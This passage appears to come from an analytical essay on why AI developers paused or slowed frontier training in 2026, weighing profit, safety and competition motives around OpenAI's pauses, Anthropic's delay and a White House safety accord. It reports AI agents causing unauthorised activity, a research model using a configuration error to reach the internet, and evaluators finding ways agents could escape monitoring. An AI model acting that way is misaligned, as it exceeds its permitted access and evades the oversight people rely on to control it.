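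Anthropic also has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful. It warned investors that a serious accident with any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that wanted only profit could therefore support shared safety rules, as long as they cost it no more than the accidents they prevented would have.

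### Pauses at OpenAI

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources into safety. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it did so because its AI agents had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

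OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

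A strict win maximiser with a committed budget would not have paused unless it thought pausing would help it win later. A profit maximiser might have paused, because OpenAI's agents were already causing trouble for outsiders. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might complain, sue or stop buying its products. This harm is more like the accidents in Tsoy's model, where a careless firm loses business, than a catastrophe that harms everyone.

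In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI gave up sales for a while but stayed in the race, releasing Astra 6.2 about two months later. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found ways agents could have escaped monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

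### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better and align it more closely with human values, and it moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams. Amodei said no accident had caused the delay. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

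If Anthropic had a four-month lead and its rivals kept going, a six-week delay would be a real sacrifice, using up more than a third of that lead. Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic made such a sacrifice, because only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start and decides when the work is good enough. The company had also told investors in its October filing about a delay of more than a month, and it kept releasing products on schedule. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, since a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

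Even a real delay would be consistent with several goals. A developer seeking public benefit would value the safety work, one seeking profit would want to stop thieves from copying a model that cost billions to train, and one seeking to win would want to keep the model from rivals. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the headlines, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors approved.

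Anthropic also promised not to use a new leading model for capability research for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. As the models of mutual stopping would suggest, a developer accepts a short delay alone but a much longer one only if its rivals also have to wait.

The public-benefit structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not explain their decisions to slow down, because both companies had other possible reasons. OpenAI had just had serious security incidents, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares or had just done so. To isolate the effect of a goal, researchers would need to compare developers with different goals but similar incidents, rivals and finances, and there are too few leading developers for such a comparison.

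### From Amodei's first essay to the White House Accord

In September, Amodei had called for a slower pace in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that industry and democratic governments manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call within days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Anthropic committed only to the proposal on evaluators, and has since begun working with them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing to mean that the other proposals have to apply across the industry.

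On 29 September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It also calls for monitoring models during training as well as after release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Desai argues that the Accord has a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

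At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board will aim to review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these deadlines limits how fast a company may develop AI, so the incentive to get ahead that Gan describes remains.

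The companies have begun to discuss such limits. Hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. OpenAI had already published data on how well its models predict text after pretraining, and proposed that all developers do the same so that others could follow the pace of progress. Publishing this data would address part of the monitoring problem in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But each company would report its own results, and a developer that wanted to win could leave out its best model.
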